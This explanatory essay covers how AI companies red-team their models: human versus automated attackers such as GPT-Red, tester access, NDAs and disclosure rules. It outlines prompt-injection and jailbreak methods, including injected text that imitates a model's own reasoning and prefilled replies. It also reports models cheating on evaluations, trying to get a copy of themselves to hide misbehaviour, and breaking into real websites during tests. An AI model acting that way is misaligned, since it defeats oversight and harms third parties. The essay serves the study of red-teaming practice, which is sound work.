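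Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that these events also help teach the public how AI models fail, which has some value even if nobody finds anything new. They criticise the events for letting the public test only systems that companies have already built. A participant can report that a benefits chatbot gives bad advice in Spanish, but it is too late to object to the agency replacing its Spanish-speaking staff.

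### People and automated attackers

Automated attackers are now the main alternative to hiring more people. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that they tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that didn't work. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. But the people could build up an attack over several messages, while the automated attacks had only one, so the comparison partly measured the advantage of a longer conversation.

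By July 2026 the balance had shifted for at least one kind of attack, prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to carry out these attacks. In training, GPT-Red attacked a group of models that were learning to resist it. It earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, simple tricks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find more elaborate ones.

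OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a 2025 contest in which human testers had tried to hijack AI agents. OpenAI hadn't used these scenarios in training. The researchers replaced the human-written attack in each scenario with one written by GPT-Red and ran it against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

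GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model without special training for this task, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the target and revise them. A company that pays people to write prompt injections for scenarios like these is therefore paying for work that a widely available model can do.

If the human testers' successes were independent of GPT-Red's, the coverage formula gives a combined success rate of about 86% of scenarios (1 − 0.16 × 0.87), only two percentage points more than GPT-Red alone. The real figure could be anywhere from 84%, if people succeeded only where GPT-Red also did, to 97%, if they succeeded only where it failed. For a company deciding whether to keep paying human testers, how much their successes overlap with GPT-Red's matters more than the gap between GPT-Red's 84% and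 the testers' 13%.

The human attacks came from a contest, and a specialist firm with months of experience might have done better. More importantly, the contest had already fixed the agent's task, where the attacker could hide instructions and what counted as success. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it doesn't cover.

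That caution needs some qualification, since GPT-Red did find a new kind of attack. It wrote text that imitated the target model's private reasoning, so the target treated the attacker's instructions as its own thoughts. Versions of this attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. GPT-Red can therefore invent methods, but it can't easily identify a problem that nobody has described, because its training needs a definition of success before it can give a reward. People chose its goals even in its most realistic test, an attack on a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three goals they set, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, get a new item worth over $100 put on sale for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

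GPT-Red also has weaknesses within its own speciality. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it is poor at attacks that take several messages and limited at hiding instructions in images, and that OpenAI will rely on human testers for both. OpenAI had trained it on both kinds of attack, so they seem to be hard for it, not just unfamiliar.

When the researchers trained an early attacker model against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Training it against many defenders with different strengths made it look for each one's weakness. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. This is some of the most direct evidence that variety improves red teaming, although the variety was in the targets and the attacker was a machine. A human tester who has spent three years attacking one company's models may also have settled into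 a narrow range of attacks.

Testing of GPT-5.6 shows that a different group can find jailbreaks that a large automated search misses. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips looking for universal jailbreaks. The best one solved 10% of a set of cyberattack tasks against the safeguards in place at the time, and OpenAI's fixes cut that to zero. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also attacked the safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round before launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

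The institute may have succeeded partly because of its access. It saw the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and received immediate feedback on which messages the safeguards had flagged. The four private organisations received similar feedback, but OpenAI doesn't list the policy wording among the things it gave them. OpenAI also doesn't say in the card when the institute's rounds took place relative to the other tests, so the safeguards it broke may have been weaker than the final ones. Even so, another group found serious flaws with a few hours of work during the most intensive testing OpenAI had done until then.

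### Judging how serious a flaw is

Producing a dangerous answer and recognising it as dangerous are separate skills, and the best person for one may be poor at the other. Suppose a crowdworker with a talent for jailbreaks has a 50% chance of getting dangerous virology advice out of a model but only a 10% chance of realising that it is dangerous. The chance of a useful report is 5%. A virologist who is worse at jailbreaks might have a 20% chance of getting the advice and a 90% chance of recognising it, which gives 18%. If the virologist reviews the crowdworker's transcripts, the chance rises to 45%. (These figures are invented too.)

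A company can therefore get more from a mixed team by having the crowd produce transcripts and specialists review them than by asking everyone to do both. Expert review is expensive, however. A virologist who spends three minutes on each of 1,000 transcripts needs 50 hours, which costs $5,000 at the GPT-4 testers' rate. OpenAI used specialists in roughly this way for GPT-5.6, when biology and cybersecurity experts checked the examples it used to test its monitoring system. Some of those examples came from real use of its products, so the experts didn't have to produce them.

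In cybersecurity, measurement can replace some of this expert judgement. OpenAI counts how many hacking tasks a model completes with a promising jailbreak. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 completed 83.0% of tasks with the best jailbreak from the automated search, compared with 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability, so it would be dangerous if it got past the safeguards.

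Other harms are harder to measure, and experts don't always agree about them. Murgia found that the GPT-4 testers who worked on national security disagreed about how safe the model was. Lauren Kahn, who studies the military use of AI, was surprised by how much detail the model gave on attacking military systems. Her reaction depended on knowing how much detail an attacker needs. Someone without that knowledge might have found every answer on the subject alarming, or might not have been alarmed at all.

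Expertise is even less decisive when people disagree about what counts as harm. Singh and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behaviour. Gollo, for example, objected to the model's tone as well as its opinions, but a reviewer in California might have read the same transcript as polite, fluent English and marked it as harmless. If a company recruits testers from 29 countries but has people from one country grade their reports, it may collect reports of a wide range of flaws and then dismiss many of them.

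## How far does the company decide what a hired tester can find?

A company that has assembled a varied team still decides what the team works on, which version of the model it tests, how it records its results and when it has to stop. Any of these decisions can prevent testers from finding a flaw they could otherwise have found.

### Setting the priorities

OpenAI's staff begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm with the AI, how, and who would suffer. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the staff consider early test results, abilities they expect to have improved, past trouble with particular kinds of content and the likely uses of the product. They then draft questions for each area of testing, and outside testers can help shape these questions. One question about bias is whether the model treats people unfairly in decisions about hiring, education or credit.

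Good questions save testers time, but they also narrow the search. For example, a question can lead testers to try job and loan applications before advice on child custody. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas for outside assessors to work on. This gives assessors who want access to OpenAI's models a reason to propose work in one of those areas.

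Some testers have much less freedom. Two of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China spent their time checking for forbidden words. One worked for a social media platform whose AI writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four people on the team watched a separate set of keywords, and their meetings covered only those keywords. The other, an outside expert testing a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor online opinion. The expert wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of these terms.

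A team can work through such a list thoroughly and still miss most harmful behaviour. A chatbot that tells a diabetic to skip their insulin would pass, because the answer contains no forbidden word. The expert's manager also told testers not to try attacks already described online, assuming the engineers had fixed them. The testers would therefore have missed any that the engineers had overlooked.

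### Choosing the version of the model

The company also chooses at what stage of development testers see the model and how many of its safeguards are switched on. The table below is adapted from Ahmad and colleagues' comparison of four possibilities.

| Version | What testers can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Dangerous abilities, early enough to influence later training | Weak safeguards, and abilities that appear only after more training |
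| Before release, with some safeguards | Harmful requests that the model fails to refuse | Faults in the filters and monitoring around the finished product |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system around it | Ways past some of the filters as well as the model's own refusals | Whether the company would notice an attacker and ban them |
| After release | Ways past everything that protects the real product | Abilities that the safeguards hide, and any chance to act before users are exposed |

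Suppose a model knows how to make a nerve agent, but a filter blocks every question about it. A tester who has only the finished product sees refusals and can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the filter is hiding it. Testing the model without safeguards would reveal the knowledge, but not how well the filter works. The company needs both results to know how much safety depends on the filter, and outside testers can supply both only if the company gives them both versions.

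By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are public or nearly ready for release, with deeper access when it judges that a test needs it. Some assessors tested GPT-5's cybersecurity and biology skills with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which might reveal that it was deliberately doing badly on a test.

Other companies give testers different levels of access. According to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and xAI had each given at least one outside evaluator a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The most access Google DeepMind gave outside testers to Gemini 2.5 Pro was a version with the filters switched off. The model itself presumably still refused some requests, so testers had a less direct view of its knowledge.

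None of the four versions in the table is a model that the company's own employees are already using, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) considers a serious gap. Outsiders have often tested only the final version shortly before release, but a model can do damage inside the company long before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after many employees had access to the model.

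### Working inside the company

AI companies have responded by letting some assessors work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. These assessors mainly study risks rather than attack safeguards, but their agreements describe the companies' control over their work in unusual detail.

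Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see a selection of those tests and a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers rarely learn what an ordinary red team was unable to examine.

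Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI shows how much can depend on how a company interprets the scope of a test. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described six people working at OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, testing and internal use. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI said the pilot would provide Apollo with models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power. Both statements could be true, since all of that support might concern one part of one model's training.

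On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. That seems fair given the terms so far. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

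### Instructions, interfaces and report forms

When OpenAI looks for unfamiliar risks, it often gives red teamers open-ended instructions. In more structured projects, it specifies the subjects, the threat models and how testers should present their findings.

The interface a company gives testers affects what they can find as much as its instructions do. Testers with programming access can send thousands of variations of a prompt and measure how often the model fails, but they need to know how to write the program. Testers who use the ordinary product see what customers will see, but can try far fewer prompts. OpenAI also uses special platforms that show several answers side by side and ask set questions about them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a platform built for labelling data steers testers into specific tasks, while one that resembles ChatGPT encourages exploration. An interface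 can also make a discovery impossible, as testers who could only type to GPT-4o could not have found it imitating a user's voice.

The format of the report can also limit what testers record. OpenAI accepts whole conversations as well as single exchanges. A form with space for only one prompt, one answer and one rating could not fully record a failure that develops over several exchanges.

Suppose a tester plays a man who wants to open a café. The chatbot's first reply lists the risks. Over the next 60 messages it mentions them less and praises the plan more, until it is helping him write a resignation letter and an application to borrow against his house. If the tester submits only the last exchange, the reviewer sees someone getting help with a letter and correctly rates it "low risk". Pasting the prompt into a new chat will produce a result that looks just as harmless. Rating every exchange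 separately wouldn't help, because each one is only slightly worse than the one before. The failure is the change between the first reply and the last, which the form has no space to record.

Submitting the whole conversation solves part of the problem, but someone still has to read it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that documentation "will need to evolve" for long conversations and for models that use tools. Long conversations are also harder to turn into automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like those from red teamers, then used a separate automated check to see whether the system handled them properly. OpenAI could therefore turn one good prompt into a large test and run it on later versions. The café conversation is harder to reuse because each of the man's messages responds to the chatbot's last reply. If a new model gives a different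 third reply, the rest of the script no longer makes sense.

AI agents make reporting harder still. OpenAI points out that an agent's performance depends partly on its "harness", the software that gives it tools, keeps track of information and helps it recover from mistakes. An attack may work in one harness and fail in another, so even an exact copy of the prompt may not be enough to reproduce it.

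### How long testers get

GPT-4's outside testers had six months, and some of the model's worrying abilities were found only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025), which retold a Financial Times story. In April 2025, eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models told the newspaper that they now got just days. One current tester called this "reckless", as City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also reported. METR said it had "relatively little time" with OpenAI's o3 model, less than with the earlier o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. OpenAI denied that it had compromised on safety.

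OpenAI reported longer access in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of AI companies, saying that at least one outside evaluator had continuous access to o3 for two to three weeks. The longest reported access was also two to three weeks for GPT-5, three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. These answers don't contradict the Financial Times, because the survey asked only about the longest access. A company could truthfully answer "three weeks" if one evaluator had three weeks and ten others had four days.

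In 2026, GPT-5.6's private testers had more than a month with the model, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers had days instead of weeks to study new models. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its request limit.

A short testing period and a daily limit on requests make each other worse. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 10,000 requests and a tester can send 1,000 a day (both figures are invented). The tester has a 39% chance of seeing the failure at least once in five days and an 88% chance in three weeks. Doubling the limit would help as much as doubling the time, so a company that can't delay a launch could raise the limit instead.

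Total hours of work didn't follow the same pattern as weeks of access. GPT-4's testers put in about 2,000 hours at most, while GPT-5's much bigger group put in over 9,000. A larger team can try more ideas at once, but it can't speed up work in which each step depends on the one before. For example, testers can't check a fix until the company has made it, and if one person needs a week to understand a strange result, adding colleagues usually won't make it faster.

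Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily. The EU's code of practice for AI asks the companies that sign it to give independent evaluators adequate time, access, information and computing resources, according to the Future of Life Institute. Evaluators can cite the code when they ask for more, although they and the company may disagree about what is adequate.

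### What happens to a report

After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example from the testers and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write a new one or change how the model should behave. Some findings concern poor service for certain users, or what users would prefer. Ahmad and colleagues admit that testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable.

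GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices could have counted as a safety problem, because it might help a fraudster, or as a product fault, because the model was supposed to speak in a preset voice. OpenAI responded with safeguards and tests that detect when the model departs from that voice. It helped that staff could compare the output with the preset voice. They had no such reference for the tone that Boru Gollo objected to in GPT-4, so even a sympathetic reviewer would have found it harder to say what the model should have done instead.

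A finding can also lead to more research. Red teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. OpenAI then studied whether the model could disguise text in a way that another model could decipher.

Companies differ in how much judgement they leave to outsiders. Google DeepMind's testers chose their own methods for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they gave Google their analyses and raw data, and Google's staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Anthropic had outside groups share summaries of their early findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it could try to reproduce them. Reproducing a result is a useful check that doesn't override the tester's judgement. When a company's staff rate severity, however, they can downgrade a flaw that the tester considered serious before anyone else hears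 of it.

Published examples of flaws that remained after a tester reported them are rare. Ren and colleagues describe one, from an interview with an outsourced red teamer who tested weather-prediction software. The team got into the system, paused the sensors connected to its AI and produced fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might make good social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. The tester said that the flaw was in the system's basic design and that the defenders had no way to fix it. The interview doesn't cover what happened next, so a later redesign may have removed the flaw.

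Timing helps explain the managers' reaction. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive changes and a missed launch. Another outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of one exercise, their boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

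These are individual recollections, and more than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year. Most weren't hired outsiders, and their experience in China may not match that of testers at OpenAI or Anthropic. But both interviewees from independent red-teaming companies described pressure to go easier on the system. Two accounts are too few to show how common such pressure is, though they show that hiring an outside firm doesn't always prevent it.

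### The case for company control

Companies have good reasons to keep some control, and several appear in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers. The report points out that a company's staff know their system far better than any visitor, and it suggests giving testers a list of known weaknesses so that they don't waste time finding them again. Such a list could save a tester with five days much of the week. But knowledge of the system can narrow a tester's thinking. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for the flaws that the training suggests. A company could get some of both benefits by giving the list to only half the team.

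Security is a stronger argument. The Forum recommends that companies give assessors only the information they need and check that they can protect it. Outside tests can also harm third parties. OpenAI described an exercise run by the security company Irregular in which models were supposed to attack a simulated target with no internet access. Irregular's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site and used login details it found there.

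Keeping tests in-house doesn't remove this danger, since the Hugging Face break-in apparently happened during OpenAI's own testing. Security justifies vetting testers, checking their equipment and making them work on the company's premises, but not choosing their questions. Anthropic's agreement with METR is an attempt to separate security from the choice of questions. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything because some information would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows METR much more than the public sees, and METR publishes its conclusions.

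Companies also want findings they can act on. Ahmad and colleagues warn that results from an early version may be out of date once the company adds safeguards, and the Forum prefers open-ended tests on models that are close to release or already out. Late testing makes sense for repairing a particular filter, but when the flaw is in the design, it leaves the company with little choice except to delay the launch or accept the risk. Testing an early version as well would cost more and produce some useless reports, but staff would learn about design flaws while they could still fix them.

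## What may a tester say under a non-disclosure agreement?

A tester's contract may forbid them from telling anyone but the company about a flaw they find. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that assess its models before release. The terms differ between agreements, so one tester may be free to publish a result that another has to keep secret.

### OpenAI's contract terms

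One excerpt, the publication clause, lets testers use their findings for research, teaching and academic papers, provided the use isn't commercial and doesn't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. Testers must also send the work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews such work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit it to those grounds. A company and a tester may also disagree about what is accurate, such as whether a flaw is serious.

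The same clause makes unreleased models confidential, along with their outputs and anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. Confidentiality depends on whether OpenAI has released the model by the date the tester wants to publish, so a launch can allow the tester to publish some findings. But the clause applies to each version separately, and the early versions that testers see often never reach the public, nor do versions without safeguards.

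Another excerpt defines confidential information more broadly, as almost anything the tester learns on the job about OpenAI's business and technology, as well as the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The tester may use this information only to do the job for OpenAI. The agreement exempts information that is already public, or that the tester already had or lawfully got from someone else.

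Under a literal reading of this definition, a tester who invents a jailbreak on the job couldn't warn another company whose model has the same weakness, or show a journalist the clause that requires the tester's silence. An agreement that also contained the publication clause would be less strict, but OpenAI hasn't said which excerpts come from the same agreement.

The third excerpt, the exceptions clause, allows the most disclosure. Confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI shares the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers may also publish noncommercial work without approval if the results come from a version the public can use. Testers may disclose what a law or court requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A voluntary report to a regulator probably wouldn't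 qualify, since no law requires it.

If OpenAI had told a tester something about GPT-4 under this clause in August 2022, the tester would have had to keep it secret until August 2024. By then GPT-4 had been public for 17 months, and its successor GPT-4o for three.

Even the generous terms can keep a harmless finding secret while letting a tester publish a dangerous one. Suppose a tester finds two flaws in an early version, and OpenAI fixes one before launch but misses the other. The tester can reproduce the missed flaw on the released model and publish it at once, although the attack still works. The fixed flaw no longer endangers anyone, but it exists only in the unreleased version, so the tester needs OpenAI's approval to publish it or has to wait two years.

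### The Red Teaming Network and the biology bounty

OpenAI wrote those excerpts for assessors, and people who attack its safeguards may work under other terms. When OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it warned them that projects often involve NDAs or "remain confidential for an indefinite period". Members can still publish their own research and discuss general red-teaming practices and findings with one another. OpenAI said it had published many of its red teams' findings in system cards and blog posts, but it chooses which findings to publish and how to describe them.

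The biology bounty is stricter. For the GPT-5 round, OpenAI announced that the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and it used the same wording for GPT-5.5. The public could already use both models, so someone outside the bounty could find the same jailbreak without having promised to keep it secret, though OpenAI might close their account for breaking its terms of service. "Communications" presumably includes OpenAI's replies to entrants. If so, an entrant who thinks OpenAI wrongly rejected a report can't publish the exchange. OpenAI gave no expiry date for the NDA when it announced the permanent programme.

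| Source of the finding | Publication clause | Exceptions clause | Biology bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version the public can use | OpenAI must approve publication | Researchers may publish noncommercial work | The NDA applies |
| A version OpenAI never released | Secret unless OpenAI agrees in writing | Secret until OpenAI approves or two years pass, and longer for trade secrets | Outside the bounty |

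Google's staff wrote up the outside tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic lets METR publish its own conclusions.

### How OpenAI reviewed METR's report

A company does not necessarily use every power that a contract gives it. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions about safety alone. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

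The unflattering parts of the report support this. METR caught GPT-5.6 cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had tried in the same setup. The cheating was so common that METR couldn't say how capable the model was. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

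However, METR warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and said that nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An informal understanding is also easiest to keep when little is at stake. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 was probably not far ahead of other models, which gave OpenAI no reason to delay a launch. It is still unknown how OpenAI would handle a report that gave it a reason to delay.

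Readers can take a company's control over a report into account if they know about it. METR put the same notice on its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators describe the version they tested, their methods and the number of attempts they allowed, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The list doesn't include who had the power to approve the report.

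### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 red team

In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (November 2023), Nathan Labenz says OpenAI removed him from the GPT-4 red team for talking to outsiders. He gave a longer version on his podcast, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, included much of it in an interview with him. This is one person's account, given a year after the events.

Labenz worked at Waymark, a company that makes video advertisements with AI. As an OpenAI customer, Waymark got early access to GPT-4 in August 2022, and Labenz asked to join the safety testing. He says he worked on it 80 hours a week for two months, or roughly 640 hours, which is 16 times the most any tester Murgia interviewed had spent. He heard that others received $100 an hour, but he never asked for money and took none.

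The first version Labenz tested did whatever he asked. When he played an opponent of AI who wanted to slow it down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. It refused a direct question about how to kill as many people as possible, but answered when Labenz wrote the first few words of its reply. OpenAI's staff told him they couldn't reproduce this.

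Labenz thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release, because it wasn't capable of helping cause a catastrophe. He was more worried about its successors. He asked what conditions a model had to meet before release, and what OpenAI would do if it couldn't control a more powerful one. The staff said they couldn't discuss it. He told them he would have to raise it with someone more senior, and by his account they neither encouraged nor forbade this.

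Labenz consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who suggested he contact a member of OpenAI's board. The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, and promised to look into his concerns. Another red teamer had told OpenAI that Labenz was consulting people, and the staff who ran the project called him to a video meeting and removed him from the team. The board member then wrote to him that they had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that they would pursue the matter internally.

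Labenz discussed his testing on his podcast, but he kept quiet about the board member and his own removal until November 2023, just after the board had dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He doubted that his complaint had caused the dismissal. He said he hadn't wanted to attack OpenAI or publicise criminal uses of its model, and had worried about damaging the relationship with OpenAI. The company's website featured Waymark, which was valuable publicity for a small company. A tester who never signed an NDA could have the same reasons for silence.

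Labenz had also kept quiet about a particular flaw. GPT-4 would play a criminal who tricks people into revealing personal information, even when the prompt said that the character would go to jail if caught. He reported this during the red teaming and again after each update, and OpenAI thanked him each time. The prompt kept working until a new version refused it in November 2023, about a year after his first report, though a subtler prompt still worked.

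OpenAI's account comes mainly through Labenz. Its staff told him he had seen only an early stage of the work. They later said they had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently. OpenAI had good reason to object to his conversations, since he had described an unannounced product to people outside the company. But he had warned the staff that he would take the matter above them, and the board was responsible for overseeing the company.

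Labenz's opinion of OpenAI later improved a lot. The company launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had seen in testing. It then promised independent audits and 20% of its computing power for a new team working on the control of advanced AI. He told 80,000 Hours that the situation had been "always better than it appeared to me" at the time. OpenAI dissolved the new team in May 2024, after he gave that interview.

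Labenz's change of mind suggests that secrecy towards testers can also hurt the company. OpenAI told him so little that he couldn't work out whether it was careless or was careful but at an early stage, which was partly why he went to the board. He later advised OpenAI to tell its testers more, warning that some might otherwise become radicalised.

### How selective publication misleads readers

A company that decides which reports testers may publish can give a false impression of its models without altering any report. Suppose testers write 100 reports, of which 40 are adverse, and the company allows publication of half the adverse reports and 90% of the others. Readers then see 20 adverse reports and 54 others, so 27% of the published reports are adverse, compared with 40% of all the reports.

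The problem is that the company publishes a smaller share of its adverse reports than of its other reports. If it published half of each kind, readers would see 20 adverse reports out of 50, which is the correct 40%. Selective publication also puts more open companies at a disadvantage. A rival that published all its reports, 35% of them adverse, would look worse than this company despite having a better record.

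A company could reduce the distortion without revealing any secrets by stating how many reports it commissioned. Readers would then know that 26 were missing. The true adverse share would be 20% if all 26 were favourable and 46% if all were adverse. That range is wide, but readers could see from it that 27% might be far too low.

If a company removes three of five serious findings from a report because they reveal confidential details, the remaining two can be accurate and still make the model look safer than it is. Even stating only how many findings were removed would make the report less misleading.

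### Why companies want secrecy

Testers get better access by agreeing to confidentiality. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. It would probably have shared less if METR had been free to publish everything. METR defends this arrangement and considers it reasonable for companies to check reports for trade secrets.

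According to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold jailbreak details and test questions about weapons. One reason is that people could misuse this information. Another is that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

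These are good reasons to withhold the text of an attack, but they rarely justify withholding the conclusion. If testers reported that they had found a universal jailbreak within two days and that it still worked at launch, the public would learn something important. Attackers would learn that a jailbreak exists, which might encourage them to look for it, but they wouldn't learn how it works. OpenAI could write its informal understanding with METR into its contracts, so that the company could remove specified kinds of detail but not block a conclusion about risk. The two sides would still need someone to settle disputes over borderline cases.

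### Disclosure deadlines

In software security, researchers customarily report a flaw to the company privately and wait for an agreed period, usually 90 days, before publishing. This gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason to do so promptly, because the researcher can publish after the deadline whether or not it is fixed. OpenAI's two-year limit is about eight times as long.

Deadlines are harder to apply to AI models, especially models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. Sinha and colleagues recommend longer deadlines for flaws that nobody knows how to fix, and coordination among more of the people affected. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Both can be right, because a company can often block a particular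 attack while the weakness behind it remains. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the two separately, with the weakness as a class and each attack as an example of it.

A deadline could follow the same distinction. After 90 days, a tester might publish the kind of weakness, its severity and whether the company had responded, but withhold the attack itself until it no longer worked. The company would still have a reason to respond quickly, and the tester wouldn't be publishing instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw.

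Hired testers would need such a deadline in their contracts, because a tester who has signed an NDA can't threaten to publish. An independent researcher who finds a software flaw can credibly make that threat because they have usually promised the company nothing.

### Safe harbour for independent researchers

People who haven't signed an NDA face other obstacles. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research on released models. A company could close a researcher's account or sue. The image-generator company Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests had found what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem".

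Longpre and colleagues also report that uncertainty leads some researchers to tell only close contacts about a flaw, and may lead others to choose a less important problem because it seems less likely to get them into trouble. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred completely.

One proposal would have AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep details confidential for the agreed period.

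Longpre and colleagues argue that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, and they criticise Anthropic and Meta for reserving that decision to themselves. They suggest that universities or non-profits could decide which researchers get access. The promise would protect only people who could later show that they had followed the rules, so a criminal couldn't gain protection just by pretending to be a researcher. The promise also wouldn't prevent criminal prosecution.

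OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven companies in the study offered comprehensive protection, nearly a year after more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for it.

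Later work has focused on making flaws easier to report. A 2025 proposal, described in a Stanford HAI news article, combines safe harbours with a standard report card for flaws to help companies reproduce and sort them. It led to FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that 49 experts from 32 organisations helped develop, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. It builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reported, and extends the idea to research on unsafe model behaviour.

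But adoption is voluntary, and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

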